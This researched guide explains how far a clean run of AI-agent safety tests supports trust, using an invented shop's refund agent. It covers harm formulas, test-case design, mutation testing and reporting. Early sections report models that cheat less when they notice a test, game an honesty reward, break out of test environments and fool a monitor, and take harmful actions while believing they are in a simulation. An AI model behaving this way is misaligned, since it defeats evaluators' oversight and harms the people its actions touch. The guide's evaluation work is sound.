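A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 fits this explanation. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave the model a task that it could finish by cheating. It cheated in 34 percent of trials, but in only 7 percent when the prompt included a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The added line revealed both that this was a test and what it measured, which may be why it worked when Hsu and Arnesen's plain announcement didn't.

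peralice calls the results very tentative. They come from one environment and one added line, which the author picked as the most telling change in an earlier experiment. On a whole suite of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable flaw. If that pattern holds on more tasks, a low score on obvious traps will be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

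A model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. During its incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic took this as a sign of what the model believed. By September, Anthropic had changed its view after rerunning parts of the episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model's actions didn't meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So a model's own account of whether it recognized a test isn't reliable enough to use for correcting its score.

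Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs in the recreated exercise, down from 80 percent for Mythos 5. In the simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, they took such actions only after their output stated that the environment was simulated. This was correct, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. With real systems, the models might avoid harmful actions, or their reasoning might lead them to the same mistake as Mythos 5.

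Training can encourage this kind of attention to the grader. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, still in training, had begun to address notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added many disclaimers to get a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the training tasks.

Even a result with no failures therefore needs careful interpretation. After its models broke out of a test environment earlier in 2026, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. But six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note cautioning that "the absence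 of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It advised reading such results together with the findings on evaluation awareness, the failures that remain and the limits of monitoring.

The shop's 40 cases are probably easy to recognize as tests because their customers are made up and their databases are tidy. An agent that recognizes a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would, so the owner can't correct the score by subtracting a few points. Comparing the agent's test results with its decisions in similar real conversations, as Hsu and Arnesen did, would show the size and direction of the difference, but the owner can't do this until the agent is in use.

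### From failure rate to harm

Even if all the other premises are true, a low failure rate isn't yet a small amount of harm. For N conversations, the expected harm is

N × (q₁f₁s₁ + q₂f₂s₂ + …)

where q is the share of conversations in which a given situation arises, f is how often the agent fails in it, and s is the average cost of a failure. The table applies this to 100,000 conversations with the shop's agent and its two hidden faults. The costs are invented.

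| Fault | Share of conversations | Failure rate | Failures | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a forbidden refund | 30% | 20% | 6,000 | $40 | $240,000 |
| Confuses two customers with the same name | 0.01% | 50% | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |

The first fault causes 1,200 times as many failures but costs only 24 times as much. If each confusion cost $48,000, as it might if the agent revealed the address of someone in hiding, the two faults would be equally expensive. A pass rate can't show how much each failure costs. Yu and colleagues found that 79 percent of their 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail results. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the degrees they use.

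Yu and colleagues propose a way to bring exposure into the result. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They illustrate it with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, and the prevalence of each kind of request in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their four published results don't follow from the formula:

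| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Published result, per million queries | Recalculated, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 10 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 70 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,014 |

Swapping the prevalences for violence and sexual content reproduces the published figures for both, so the rows were probably mixed up. Violence is the largest source of exposure in the published table, but sexual content is the largest in the recalculated one. If the mistake is in the prevalence column instead, the published results are right. Either way, the number of harmful requests that get through differs several hundredfold between categories, even though all the refusal rates are above 80 percent.

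The formula also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts of the same kind, and that past conversations predict future ones. It counts an answered request as a failure even if the answer does no harm. It leaves out severity, which Yu and colleagues treat as a separate part of risk. One answer that helps someone hurt themselves could matter more than thousands of answers with sexual content.

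Past prevalence doesn't predict future harm when there are attackers, because they can repeat whatever works. In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cuts the failure rate by a factor of 18. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 19 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 88 percent chance in 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, and a weak attack may never work no matter how often it is repeated. In a separate test of attacks that unfold over several messages, OpenAI gives the model credit only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed, which is closer to how a persistent attacker would test it.

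Whether a failure does harm also depends on whether it is caught in time. In the most serious of the AISI runs, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer caught it. AISI writes that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance. A second check that stops nine in ten failures reduces harm as much as making the agent fail a tenth as often. But the check can share a weakness with the agent. Anthropic's monitor, for example, accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated.

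### What the 40 passes do support

The passes suggest that the agent probably doesn't fail often on ordinary refunds under the test's conditions, and they give the owner a baseline for judging later changes. They are good evidence that the agent is worth trying with customers, but not that it can safely control the shop's money on its own.

The owner can close part of the gap by giving the agent less power instead of collecting more evidence. If the order system shows the agent only the logged-in customer's records, the agent can't refund another customer with the same name, and no test has to rule that fault out. If a person approves every refund and really checks each one, a wrong decision by the agent takes a minute of staff time instead of losing $40. The 40 passes then have to support only the much smaller claim that the agent's suggestions are worth reviewing.

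## How to choose and check the cases

The owner of the invented shop has to decide whether the agent may pay refunds without a person approving each one. It helps to start from a claim that a test could contradict. A usable claim would be that, in a trial month of 1,000 conversations, the agent will cost the shop no more than $2,400 in refunds that the policy forbids; "the agent is safe" is too vague. The owner might add that the agent won't act on the wrong customer's records, pay anyone twice or obey instructions hidden in the order data. The test suite has to include situations that test each part of the claim.

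*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Singapore's government technology agency, recommends drawing up a list of risks for each application, with help from legal, product and technical staff. For example, a maker of aircraft parts should worry more about wrong technical details than about hateful language, while the maker of a companion chatbot should worry more about hateful language. The guide advises splitting a risk only if the parts need different remedies, which keeps the list short enough to use.

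### The table of situations

The next step is to list the factors that could change how the agent behaves:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Request | Order look-up, address change, refund |
| Policy | Allowed, forbidden |
| Matching records | One customer, two customers with the same name |
| Tools | Work normally, time out after acting, return old data |
| Text in the order data | Harmless, hostile |

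A forbidden look-up here is a request to see someone else's order. Whether the shop can undo an action also matters, but that mostly depends on the type of request. The shop can correct an address until the parcel leaves, but it can't take back a refund once the bank has paid it. The owner therefore uses reversibility to decide how many cases to write, rather than treating it as a separate factor.

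A test set should include ambiguous tasks and tool faults. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) describes agents that notice a task is missing something and invent it instead of asking the user. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents sometimes make up results even when the tool returns an error message. If the tool silently cuts its answer short, the agent gets no error message at all.

The kind of tool fault also matters. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations passed 92 percent of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 47.5 percent of those in which it returned bad data. A suite that tests only time-outs would miss the bad-data cases, which these agents failed more often.

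The shop's five factors give 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. Sixteen make no sense, because a look-up has no action that could time out, and a correct agent never reaches the action if the policy forbids the request. Of the remaining 56, 30 combine two or more complications, such as hostile text and old data. Forty cases can't cover all 56, so the owner allows at most one complication per case and puts both kinds of tool fault in one column, which leaves a table with 24 cells. The limit of one complication also follows the advice of Goh and colleagues that a test prompt should target a single risk, so that a failure has a clear cause. However, the suite will miss faults that appear only when two complications occur together.

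### How many cases each situation needs

The minimum number of cases depends on how often a situation arises and how much a failure costs. The owner assumes that 30 percent of the 1,000 conversations will be forbidden refund requests, at $40 each. If the agent paid all of them, the shop would lose $12,000, so a limit of $2,400 means a failure rate of at most 20 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a fault that occurs in a share f of the cases, the suite needs

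n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

cases, rounded up. For f = 20 percent this is 14. A limit of $600 would mean a failure rate of 5 percent and take 59 cases.

Frequency gives almost no reason to test customers with the same name, since the trial would probably not include any. But revealing one customer's address to another could do serious harm, so the owner wants to catch the fault if the agent makes the mistake half the time. That takes five cases. The owner also wants at least two cases in every refund cell, because refunds are irreversible, and accepts some gaps among the cheaper mistakes. The table shows the number of cases in the old suite and in a new one of the same size:

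| Request | No complication | Same name | Tool fault | Hostile text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed refund | 32 → 6 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 2 | 32 → 14 |
| Forbidden refund | 2 → 8 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 2 → 14 |
| Allowed address change | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 2 → 4 |
| Forbidden address change | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 2 |
| Allowed look-up | 4 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 3 |
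| Forbidden look-up | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 3 |
| Total | 40 → 19 | 0 → 7 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 6 | 40 → 40 |

The old suite had cases in four of the 24 cells, and the new one has cases in 19. The agent pays a fifth of forbidden refunds, and the chance of catching this fault rises from 36 to more than 95 percent. The agent also confuses customers who have the same name, and the chance of catching that rises from zero to 99 percent. Both figures assume that the faults are as common in the complicated cases as in the simple ones.

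Some cells still contain few cases. For example, if three of the four tool faults in allowed refunds are time-outs, an agent would have to pay twice after at least 63 percent of time-outs for the suite to have a 95 percent chance of revealing the problem.

The new suite tests ordinary refunds less thoroughly. If the agent fails 5 percent of allowed refunds, 32 independent cases have an 81 percent chance of revealing at least one failure, while 14 have a 51 percent chance. But if the old cases came from four templates, as in the earlier example, their chance was only 42 percent, so 14 separately written cases do better. The plain pass rate is also a worse guide to ordinary use than before, so to estimate a success rate, the owner has to weight each cell's result by how often that cell occurs in real use. The owner can keep the old cases as a cheap regression suite.

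### What each source of cases misses

No single source can fill the whole table:

| Source | What it supplies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Common requests in customers' own words | Rare situations, new features, customers who gave up |
| Past failures | Faults that really happen | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Experts on the refund policy | Difficult exceptions, with the right answer | Whatever seems too obvious to write down |
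| Hostile testers | Attacks that work on this agent | Accidents with honest customers |
| A language model | Many cases for any cell, quickly | Vague or annoyed customers, and situations the prompt leaves out |

Tu and colleagues attribute many defects in published test suites to the experts' blind spot, meaning that people who have written a solution forget which of its choices they never explained.

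The weakness of language models is clearest when a model plays the customer. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users write longer and cleaner messages than real ones, give more positive feedback and are easier to satisfy. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users are also more polite and more likely to ask questions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) summarizes a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 real people, which concluded that many simulators create an "easy mode" for the agent.

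By contrast, *SWE-Together* (2026) had four annotators compare simulated and real users of coding agents, and they mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46 percent of 312 judgments, which isn't reliably different from guessing. But the confidence interval for their accuracy extends to almost 60 percent, and a simulated user can look real without being as hard to help. The shop can reasonably use a model to play its customers if someone compares a few of the conversations with real ones, but the annoyed customers should come from real transcripts.

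Goh and colleagues used attack templates to turn 1,600 basic prompts into 33,600 harder ones. This is a good way to find which attacks work, but the variants are far from independent cases.

### MANTRA: cases from a written procedure

Many organizations already have a manual that tells staff what to do. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns such manuals into test cases. A program divides the manual into passages, records which passages refer to each other and selects a connected group, favoring parts that earlier cases covered little. A language model then writes a situation with names and amounts, and a list of checks on the agent's tool calls. For the shop, the checks might require the agent to look up an order before paying, and forbid payment after the return deadline.

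The model may have misread the manual, so MANTRA also has it independently describe the same passages as formal rules for when the agent may use each tool and what then changes. A solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical conditions, compares these rules with the checks. It looks for a sequence of up to 16 tool calls that passes all the checks but breaks the rules. Such a sequence, for example one in which the agent pays without looking up the order, probably means that a check is missing. The solver also looks for sequences that obey the rules but fail exactly one check, because that check may be too strict. A model proposes repairs for up to five rounds, and anything still unresolved goes to a person.

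The researchers generated 703 cases from six manuals, including the retail policy of a later version of τ-bench, and kept 285. They read every accepted case and removed a few with technical faults, such as checks that demanded an exact string. They found no case in which both versions contained the same misreading, but GPT-5.4 wrote both versions, and the solver can't detect a mistake that they share. They didn't review the unresolved cases. If complicated rules cause more conflicts, the finished suite will be easier than the manual's rules as a whole.

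Checks on tool calls can catch an agent that reaches the right result by a forbidden route, which a check of the final database can't. But these checks can't show whether the agent asked the customer for confirmation, since that happens in the conversation. MANTRA also depends on what the manual covers. If the shop's refund policy doesn't mention customers with the same name, the generated cases are unlikely to include them, however many there are.

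### ProbeAgent: cases from observed failures

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failure instead. A model reads the transcript and proposes a cause, including the condition that triggered the failure. It writes "sibling" tasks that keep this condition but change the subject, the data or the output format, and the same agent attempts them. If there are at least three siblings and the same error appears in at least two thirds of them, ProbeAgent attributes the error to the agent's general behavior. If the error appears in none, ProbeAgent treats the failure as specific to the original task.

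Suppose the shop's agent sends a refund to the wrong Anna Schmidt. One sibling case might be an address change with two customers called Peter Novak, and another a look-up with two called Maria Rossi. If the agent picks the wrong customer in those cases too, the shop has found a failure mode that should have its own column in the table. If it doesn't, the shop can add the original case to the regression suite.

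Of the 119 explanations that Huang and colleagues tested in this way, only 20 met the two-thirds standard, 26 recurred in some siblings but fell short of it, 48 recurred in none, and 25 had too few siblings for a verdict. A developer who treats every failure as a general weakness will therefore often be wrong. But a test with three siblings can easily miss an error that does recur. An error with a 30 percent chance of appearing in each sibling would be absent from all three 34 percent of the time. The counts also depend on a language model's judgment of whether two errors were the same.

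ProbeAgent can find other failures along the way, but each set of siblings starts from a known error. A suite that grows only this way will have many cases in areas where the agent has failed before and none elsewhere.

### Seeded faults

Filling every cell of the table doesn't show that the suite would catch any faults. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites evidence from conventional software that, among suites of the same size, code coverage is only weakly related to a suite's ability to find faults. A more direct check is mutation testing, in which testers put known faults into the agent and count how many the suite catches. Bhardwaj lists four parts of an agent that a tester can alter: the prompt, the tools, the model and the context.

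The shop's owner could make five faulty copies of the agent. Suppose each copy fails whenever its situation arises:

| Seeded fault | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores the return deadline | Caught | Caught |
| It always takes the first customer found | Missed | Caught |
| It repeats a refund call that timed out | Missed | Caught |
| It follows notes in the order data | Missed | Caught |
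| It no longer asks for confirmation | Missed | Missed |

Both suites miss the last fault because their grader checks only the final database. More cases wouldn't catch it, but a grader that checks the conversation would.

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses seeded faults to check AgentEval, a system that writes its own tests. AgentEval can only chat with the agent. It holds 12 to 16 exploratory conversations and turns them into a graph of the agent's actions, such as "request confirmation", and the customer actions that lead from one step to the next. For each step in the graph, it writes tests that disrupt the normal course, for example by withdrawing a request just before the agent should ask for confirmation. Other tests repeat ordinary workflows. A language model decides from the conversation alone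 whether the agent passed.

The researchers tried this on four customer-service agents, for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank. They seeded three kinds of fault:

| Where the fault is | Faults seeded | Caught on average |
|---|---|---|
| One reply in a finished transcript | 89 | 74.3 (83%) |
| One policy rule in the agent's prompt | 32 | 28.0 (88%) |
| One tool that returns or writes wrong data | 29 | 17.0 (59%) |

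For the retail agent, the system caught only 43 percent of the tool faults. The agent may have coped with some of the missed faults, since it sometimes worked out the right value from the context or noticed the error and handed the customer to a person.

These rates probably overstate how well the system finds faults. The researchers based each fault on a test that the agent had passed, checked that the fault was relevant to the test and visible in the conversation, and ran only the related tests. The rates therefore show how well the system recognizes a fault when it has a suitable test, not how often it has one. The system also found real faults. For example, the retail agent canceled a $360.55 order before asking the customer to confirm, and when asked, the customer withdrew the request.

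The reported false-alarm rates were between 1 and 7 percent, depending on the agent and the type of test. A second model with access to the agents' code classified the alarms, but when people checked the 150 it considered real, they confirmed only 86, so the actual rates are probably somewhat higher.

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) seeded faults without first looking at the tests, making 1,084 altered versions of ten systems in which several agents share the work. In a customer-service example, one alteration let the agent that answers common questions change passengers' seats. For 177 of the versions, at least one test could make an agent take an action that the original forbade. A suite modeled on developers' quick checks caught 56 percent of these 177, one modeled on task-success benchmarks caught 50 percent, and a random tenth of all the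 tests caught 40 percent. Such suites rarely include requests for forbidden actions, so they reveal a missing restriction only if the agent takes a forbidden action without being asked.

The full set of tests caught all 177 versions, but only because the researchers counted a version as detectable if one of those tests could detect it. The full set was also much larger than the other suites, so part of its lead comes from size. Even so, for every action the agent must never take, the suite needs a case designed to provoke it.

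### What a clean run is worth

The formula behind Kaur's comparison of attack campaigns also works for a suite. Let q₁ be the chance that the suite finds a failure in an unacceptable agent, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable agent. A clean run multiplies the odds that the agent is unacceptable by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

Kaur measures the strength of this evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, a clean run provides no evidence, however often the suite finds failures. Five clean runs with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85 provide 2.92 bits in total, less than the 3.17 bits from a single clean run with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1.

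For the shop, suppose an unacceptable agent pays 20 percent of forbidden refunds and an acceptable one pays 1 percent. Looking only at this fault:

| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden refunds in the suite | 2 | 14 |
| q₁ | 36% | 96% |
| q₀ | 2% | 13% |
| A clean run divides the odds by | 1.5 | 20 |
| Evidence | 0.6 bits | 4.3 bits |

An owner who initially thought the agent had a 50 percent chance of being unacceptable would lower that to 40 percent if it passed every case in the old suite, and to 5 percent if it passed every case in the new one.

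Nobody knows q₁ for a real agent in advance, but Kaur's method can measure it on an agent made bad by seeded faults. If AgentEval's related tests raised a false alarm on 5 percent of good agents, a clean result would divide the odds of a prompt fault like the seeded ones by 7.6, but the odds of a tool fault by only 2.3. These estimates are rough when the experiment is small. The new suite caught four of the shop's five seeded faults, which is compatible with a detection rate from 38 to 96 percent, even if the five were a random sample of possible faults. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires agents that someone has already found acceptable.

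Grading that sometimes rejects correct work weakens the evidence from a failed run but not from a clean one. Suppose the grader has an independent 2 percent chance of rejecting correct work on each of the 40 cases. Clean runs become rarer by the same factor for good and bad agents, so a clean run is as strong evidence as before. But a run with at least one failure now multiplies the odds that the agent is unacceptable by only 1.6, compared with 7.3 under perfect grading, and the owner would soon learn to ignore failures.

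### Whether seeded faults resemble real ones

A seeded fault is useful if tests that catch it also tend to catch real faults, which researchers call coupling. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) considers seeded faults worth testing for only if they are coupled to real ones. The evidence from ordinary software is mostly favorable. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites a study in which 73 percent of real faults were coupled to seeded ones. It also cites the objection that seeded faults usually change one place in a program, while many real faults need repairs in several.

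How good a test suite looks also depends on whether people or programs make the faults used to check it. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) describes research in which hand-planted faults made test suites look worse than they were, while carefully selected automatic ones gave a good indication of their quality. It also mentions a later study that cast doubt on whether seeded faults can replace real ones.

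*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared faults introduced into a neural network's training data or training program with faults put directly into a finished model. The faults introduced before training behaved more like real bugs but took far more computation to produce, because each one required training the model again.

None of this evidence comes from agents whose behavior depends mainly on a written prompt. Until someone measures coupling in such agents, the safest faults to seed are ones that have already happened. The shop can restore the prompt from before each repair and check whether the suite catches the fault. For tool faults, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) suggests a way to get realistic proportions. It based its mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes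 in public projects that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The shop can then use the count of caught faults to compare two suites and find gaps, but not to estimate the share of all real faults that a suite would catch.

### Checking single cases

Each case also needs a test of its own. Its author can do most of this by running four prepared attempts through the grader:

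1. A correct solution should pass.
2. A correct solution by another route should pass.
3. A nearly correct one, such as the right refund on the wrong order, should fail.
4. An agent that does nothing should fail.

For a forbidden refund, the last check works only if the grader also requires an explanation.

*Veritas* (2026) shows how often published cases fail such checks. In 27 of 82 cases from Agents' Last Exam, the grader accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In 36 of 106 cases from DeepSWE, a coding suite, the grader gave full marks to the correct fix with one part removed. In 72 of 500 cases from a third suite, a model judge gave different verdicts on identical input.

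A test case can be defective even if a correct solution passes it and an idle agent fails it. Huang and colleagues ran these two checks on tasks that ProbeAgent generated, across 1,451 rounds of writing and revision. The checks rejected 349 versions, and a reviewing model then rejected another 638 that had passed them. The most common problem was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. Neither a correct solution nor an idle agent would take such a shortcut, so the two checks would miss it. Cases written by people may have fewer such defects, but the shop's owner should still ask someone to try to pass them without doing the intended work.

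Language models are useful reviewers because they methodically compare the instructions, reference solution, grader and environment. Tu and colleagues ran five models on 50 biology cases in which experts had separately corrected 24 problems. The best single model found 13 of them and the five together found 20, for less than $15. All five also flagged a reference solution that silently dropped two samples, an error the experts had missed. But the models produced 383 findings in total, including duplicates and many minor warnings, so a person still had to sort them.

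Reading the cases and reading the agent's failures reveal different defects. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of the coding suite that OpenAI had stopped recommending, a model compared each task's instructions with its tests, and a human reviewed what it flagged. This check identified 161 of the 731 tasks as defective. Running strong agents and examining their failures identified 54, including 39 that the first check had missed. Overall, the project repaired 391 tasks and removed 89.

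When an agent fails, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent or the case is at fault. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) offers a workable rule. If the instructions clearly state a requirement and the agent ignores it, the agent is at fault. If the agent would have had to guess what the grader would accept, the case is defective, even if the agent also made mistakes. The reviewer should check a sample of passes in the same way, because repairing only the cases that the agent fails will raise its score.

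### Adding, retiring and splitting cases

A sound case can become wrong within months, since the shop may extend its return deadline or a tool may start to return dates in a new format. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) argues for maintaining Terminal-Bench continuously, like any other program, and notes that tasks that rely on live services can become easier or harder after an audit. Its reviewers found that reading the tasks alone did not reliably reveal such drift, so they also collect run records and users' complaints. Rerunning the shop's four prepared attempts every month would catch much of this drift.

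The owner should add a case when a customer reports a new kind of failure, when the agent gets a new tool, or when no existing case catches a deliberately planted fault. Some of the new cases should go into the held-out set. The owner should delete a case if a policy change has made its expected result wrong, or if people can't agree on the right result. The owner shouldn't delete a case just because the agent always passes it, since the next model may fail it.

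Splitting a label makes sense when it covers two kinds of case with different results. If the agent passes all the time-out cases but fails on old data, "tool fault" should become two columns, each with its own minimum number of cases. A single case should also be split if an agent can fail it for unrelated reasons, such as a refund request where two customers share a name and the deadline has passed. Two simpler cases would show which problem the agent has, and the combined case is worth keeping only if the agent passes both simpler ones and still fails it.

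Any of these changes can affect the score, so the owner should number each version of the suite and run the current agent on both the old and new versions before switching.

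## How to report a pass so that it is not read as proof of safety

The owner of the invented shop has to describe the test result to people who weren't there, such as the company that processes the shop's payments. Someone who reads only the obvious summary, "The agent passed all 40 safety tests," will probably conclude that the agent is safe. A few changes make this mistake less likely.

### Rewriting the sentence

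The words "safety tests" should go first, because only two of the 40 cases contain a request that the agent should refuse. A plain list of the cases gives the reader the proportions:

> The agent passed 40 of 40 customer-service cases: 32 refund requests that the policy allows, two that it forbids, four order look-ups and two address changes.

The meaning of "passed" depends on the number of attempts, the grader and the conditions. The reader also needs to know that the test system limited refunds to $50, while the real payment tool has no limit.

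> The agent attempted each case once, on December 1, 2026, with made-up customers and refunds of up to $50. The grader checked only the final database.

Many readers will take "40 of 40" to mean that the agent never fails, so the next addition is the upper bound:

> An agent that fails 7.2 percent of such requests would still have a 5 percent chance of this result.

This bound applies only to cases like those in the suite, not to requests from the shop's real customers, and it is calculated as if the cases were independent. If the 32 refunds from four templates have the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, and every kind of request has the same average failure rate, the bound for the whole suite rises to about 15 percent. The owner should report both figures.

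The hardest part is to say what the suite left out, since nobody can list the situations they haven't thought of. But the owner can list the empty cells in the table of situations and the mistakes that the grader couldn't have noticed:

> No case included two customers with the same name, a tool fault or an attack. The grader could not detect whether the agent asked customers to confirm.

### The finished statement

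The short version is for anyone who will read only one paragraph:

> On December 1, 2026, the shop's agent passed 40 of 40 made-up customer-service cases, with one attempt at each. It could still fail up to 7 percent of similar requests, or about 15 percent if near-copies among the cases are given less weight. Only two cases tested whether it refuses a forbidden refund. None tested tool faults, attacks or customers who share a name. The result supports letting the agent suggest refunds for a person to approve, but not letting it pay them without approval.

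The full version is for people who have to check the claim or build on it:

| Entry | The invented shop's statement |
|---|---|
| Question | May the agent handle refunds for real customers? |
| Agent | Version 1 of the instructions, with the exact model, tools and settings listed |
| Cases | 40, written by the owner: 32 allowed refunds from four templates, two forbidden refunds, four order look-ups, two address changes |
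| Trials | One per case; this was the first run, and nobody has changed the agent since |
| Conditions | Made-up customers, short conversations, tools that always worked, refunds of up to $50 |
| Grader | Code that compared the final database with the expected one; nobody read the conversations |
| Result | 40 passes, no failures |
| Upper bound on the failure rate, all cases | 7.2% if the cases are independent; about 15% allowing for the templates |
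| Upper bound by type of request | Allowed refunds 8.9% (about 25% allowing for the templates), look-ups 53%, address changes 78%, forbidden refunds 78% |
| Check of the suite | It caught one of five faults planted on purpose |
| Not tested | Customers with the same name, tool faults, hostile text, requests about other people's orders, long conversations, whether the agent asks for confirmation |
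| Supported use | Suggesting refunds that a person checks |
| Unsupported use | Paying refunds without approval |
| Expires | When the model, instructions, tools or refund policy change, or when customers start to ask for different things |

All the bounds are one-sided, and the 95 percent confidence applies to each one separately. If the four types of request are independent, the chance that all four bounds hold at once may be only about 81 percent.

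The planted faults are worth including in the table because a reader who sees that the suite missed four of five will give the 40 passes less weight, even without following the statistics.

### The strongest claim a sample allows

Kaur's "claims ladder" shows how many failure-free cases a tester needs before making each of several claims. The tester picks the column for the failure rate that would be unacceptable. The last column applies the same formulas to the shop and gives, for each claim, the lowest failure rate for which 40 failure-free cases would justify it.

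| Claim after a clean result | Cases needed for a 1% rate | For 0.1% | For 0.01% | 40 cases are enough from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate has a stated upper bound | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any rate |
| The odds of this rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 3.4% |
| An agent with this rate would pass every case less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 7.2% |
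| The odds have fallen by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 10.6% |
| The odds have fallen by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 19.6% |

The rows about odds compare the chosen rate with a rate half as high. Kaur also includes a column for a rate of 0.001 percent. At that rate, every claim except the upper bound requires more than 100,000 cases, the most Kaur considers feasible.

If the shop's owner is worried about a 1 percent failure rate, 40 cases support only the claim in the top row. A developer who runs the 520 prompts of AdvBench without a failure can make a much stronger claim, that the odds of a 1 percent rate have fallen by a factor of ten. The same result can't rule out a danger that might occur once in 10,000 prompts, because it supports only an upper bound of one in 174. Kaur wants the developer to state that bound instead of writing that no harmful outputs appeared.

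The ladder is strict because it compares an unacceptable agent with an acceptable one that still fails half as often. Telling a 1 percent failure rate from a 0.1 percent rate would take 255 cases instead of 458 for a tenfold change in the odds. The ladder deals only with sample size. A tester could reach the bottom row with 915 rewordings of one question, and readers would not know unless the report also described how the cases are related.

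### Which fields of Kaur's template matter most

Kaur's reporting template covers this and more. It has 22 fields, which a developer fills in separately for each model and each category of harm. Four groups of fields do most of the work:

- **The counts and their unit.** With the number of trials, the number of failures and a definition of one trial, a reader can recalculate the rate and its bound. A percentage alone doesn't allow this, since 0 percent could mean none in 20 or none in 20,000.
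- **The dependence between trials.** Kaur asks for the exact bound on the plain counts and a second bound that models the dependence. The 7.2 and 15 percent in the shop's statement are such a pair.
- **How often the test catches a bad model, and how often it flags an acceptable one.** A clean result is evidence only if these two rates differ.
- **The claim itself.** The developer names the highest row of the ladder that the test supports. If the danger may be too rare for any feasible benchmark, the developer says that clean results can't certify its absence and names the other evidence.

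Kaur writes that a laboratory already holds all the necessary data. That is plausible for the counts but less so for the detection rates. The shop's owner can estimate the first detection rate from the planted faults and write "unknown" for the second.

A report on an agent also needs to include the scoring rule, the agent's tools and safeguards, and a list of untested situations. The template has no field for any of these, although Kaur stresses elsewhere that changing the scoring rule changes the failure rate.

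### What developers and benchmark authors disclose

Few developers have published even the counts behind their harm rates. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. That rate is probably from Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which reports four flagged prompts out of 328. None of the nine documents described how the trials depended on each other.

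Kaur calls the review preliminary, and its newest document is from May 2025, so it can't show how developers report results in late 2026. At least one developer now includes a written warning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card has an added note that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability. The warning is useful, but readers can't derive an upper bound on the failure rate from it.

Benchmark builders often leave out basic facts too. Li and colleagues tried to compare 45 agent-safety benchmarks and related resources, and 26 lacked at least one basic detail, such as the number of tasks or tools. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks (34 percent) state which risks they leave uncovered. The share that would help a buyer may be even lower, because they also counted limitations such as contaminated data, which is a flaw in the test and not a situation it leaves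 out.

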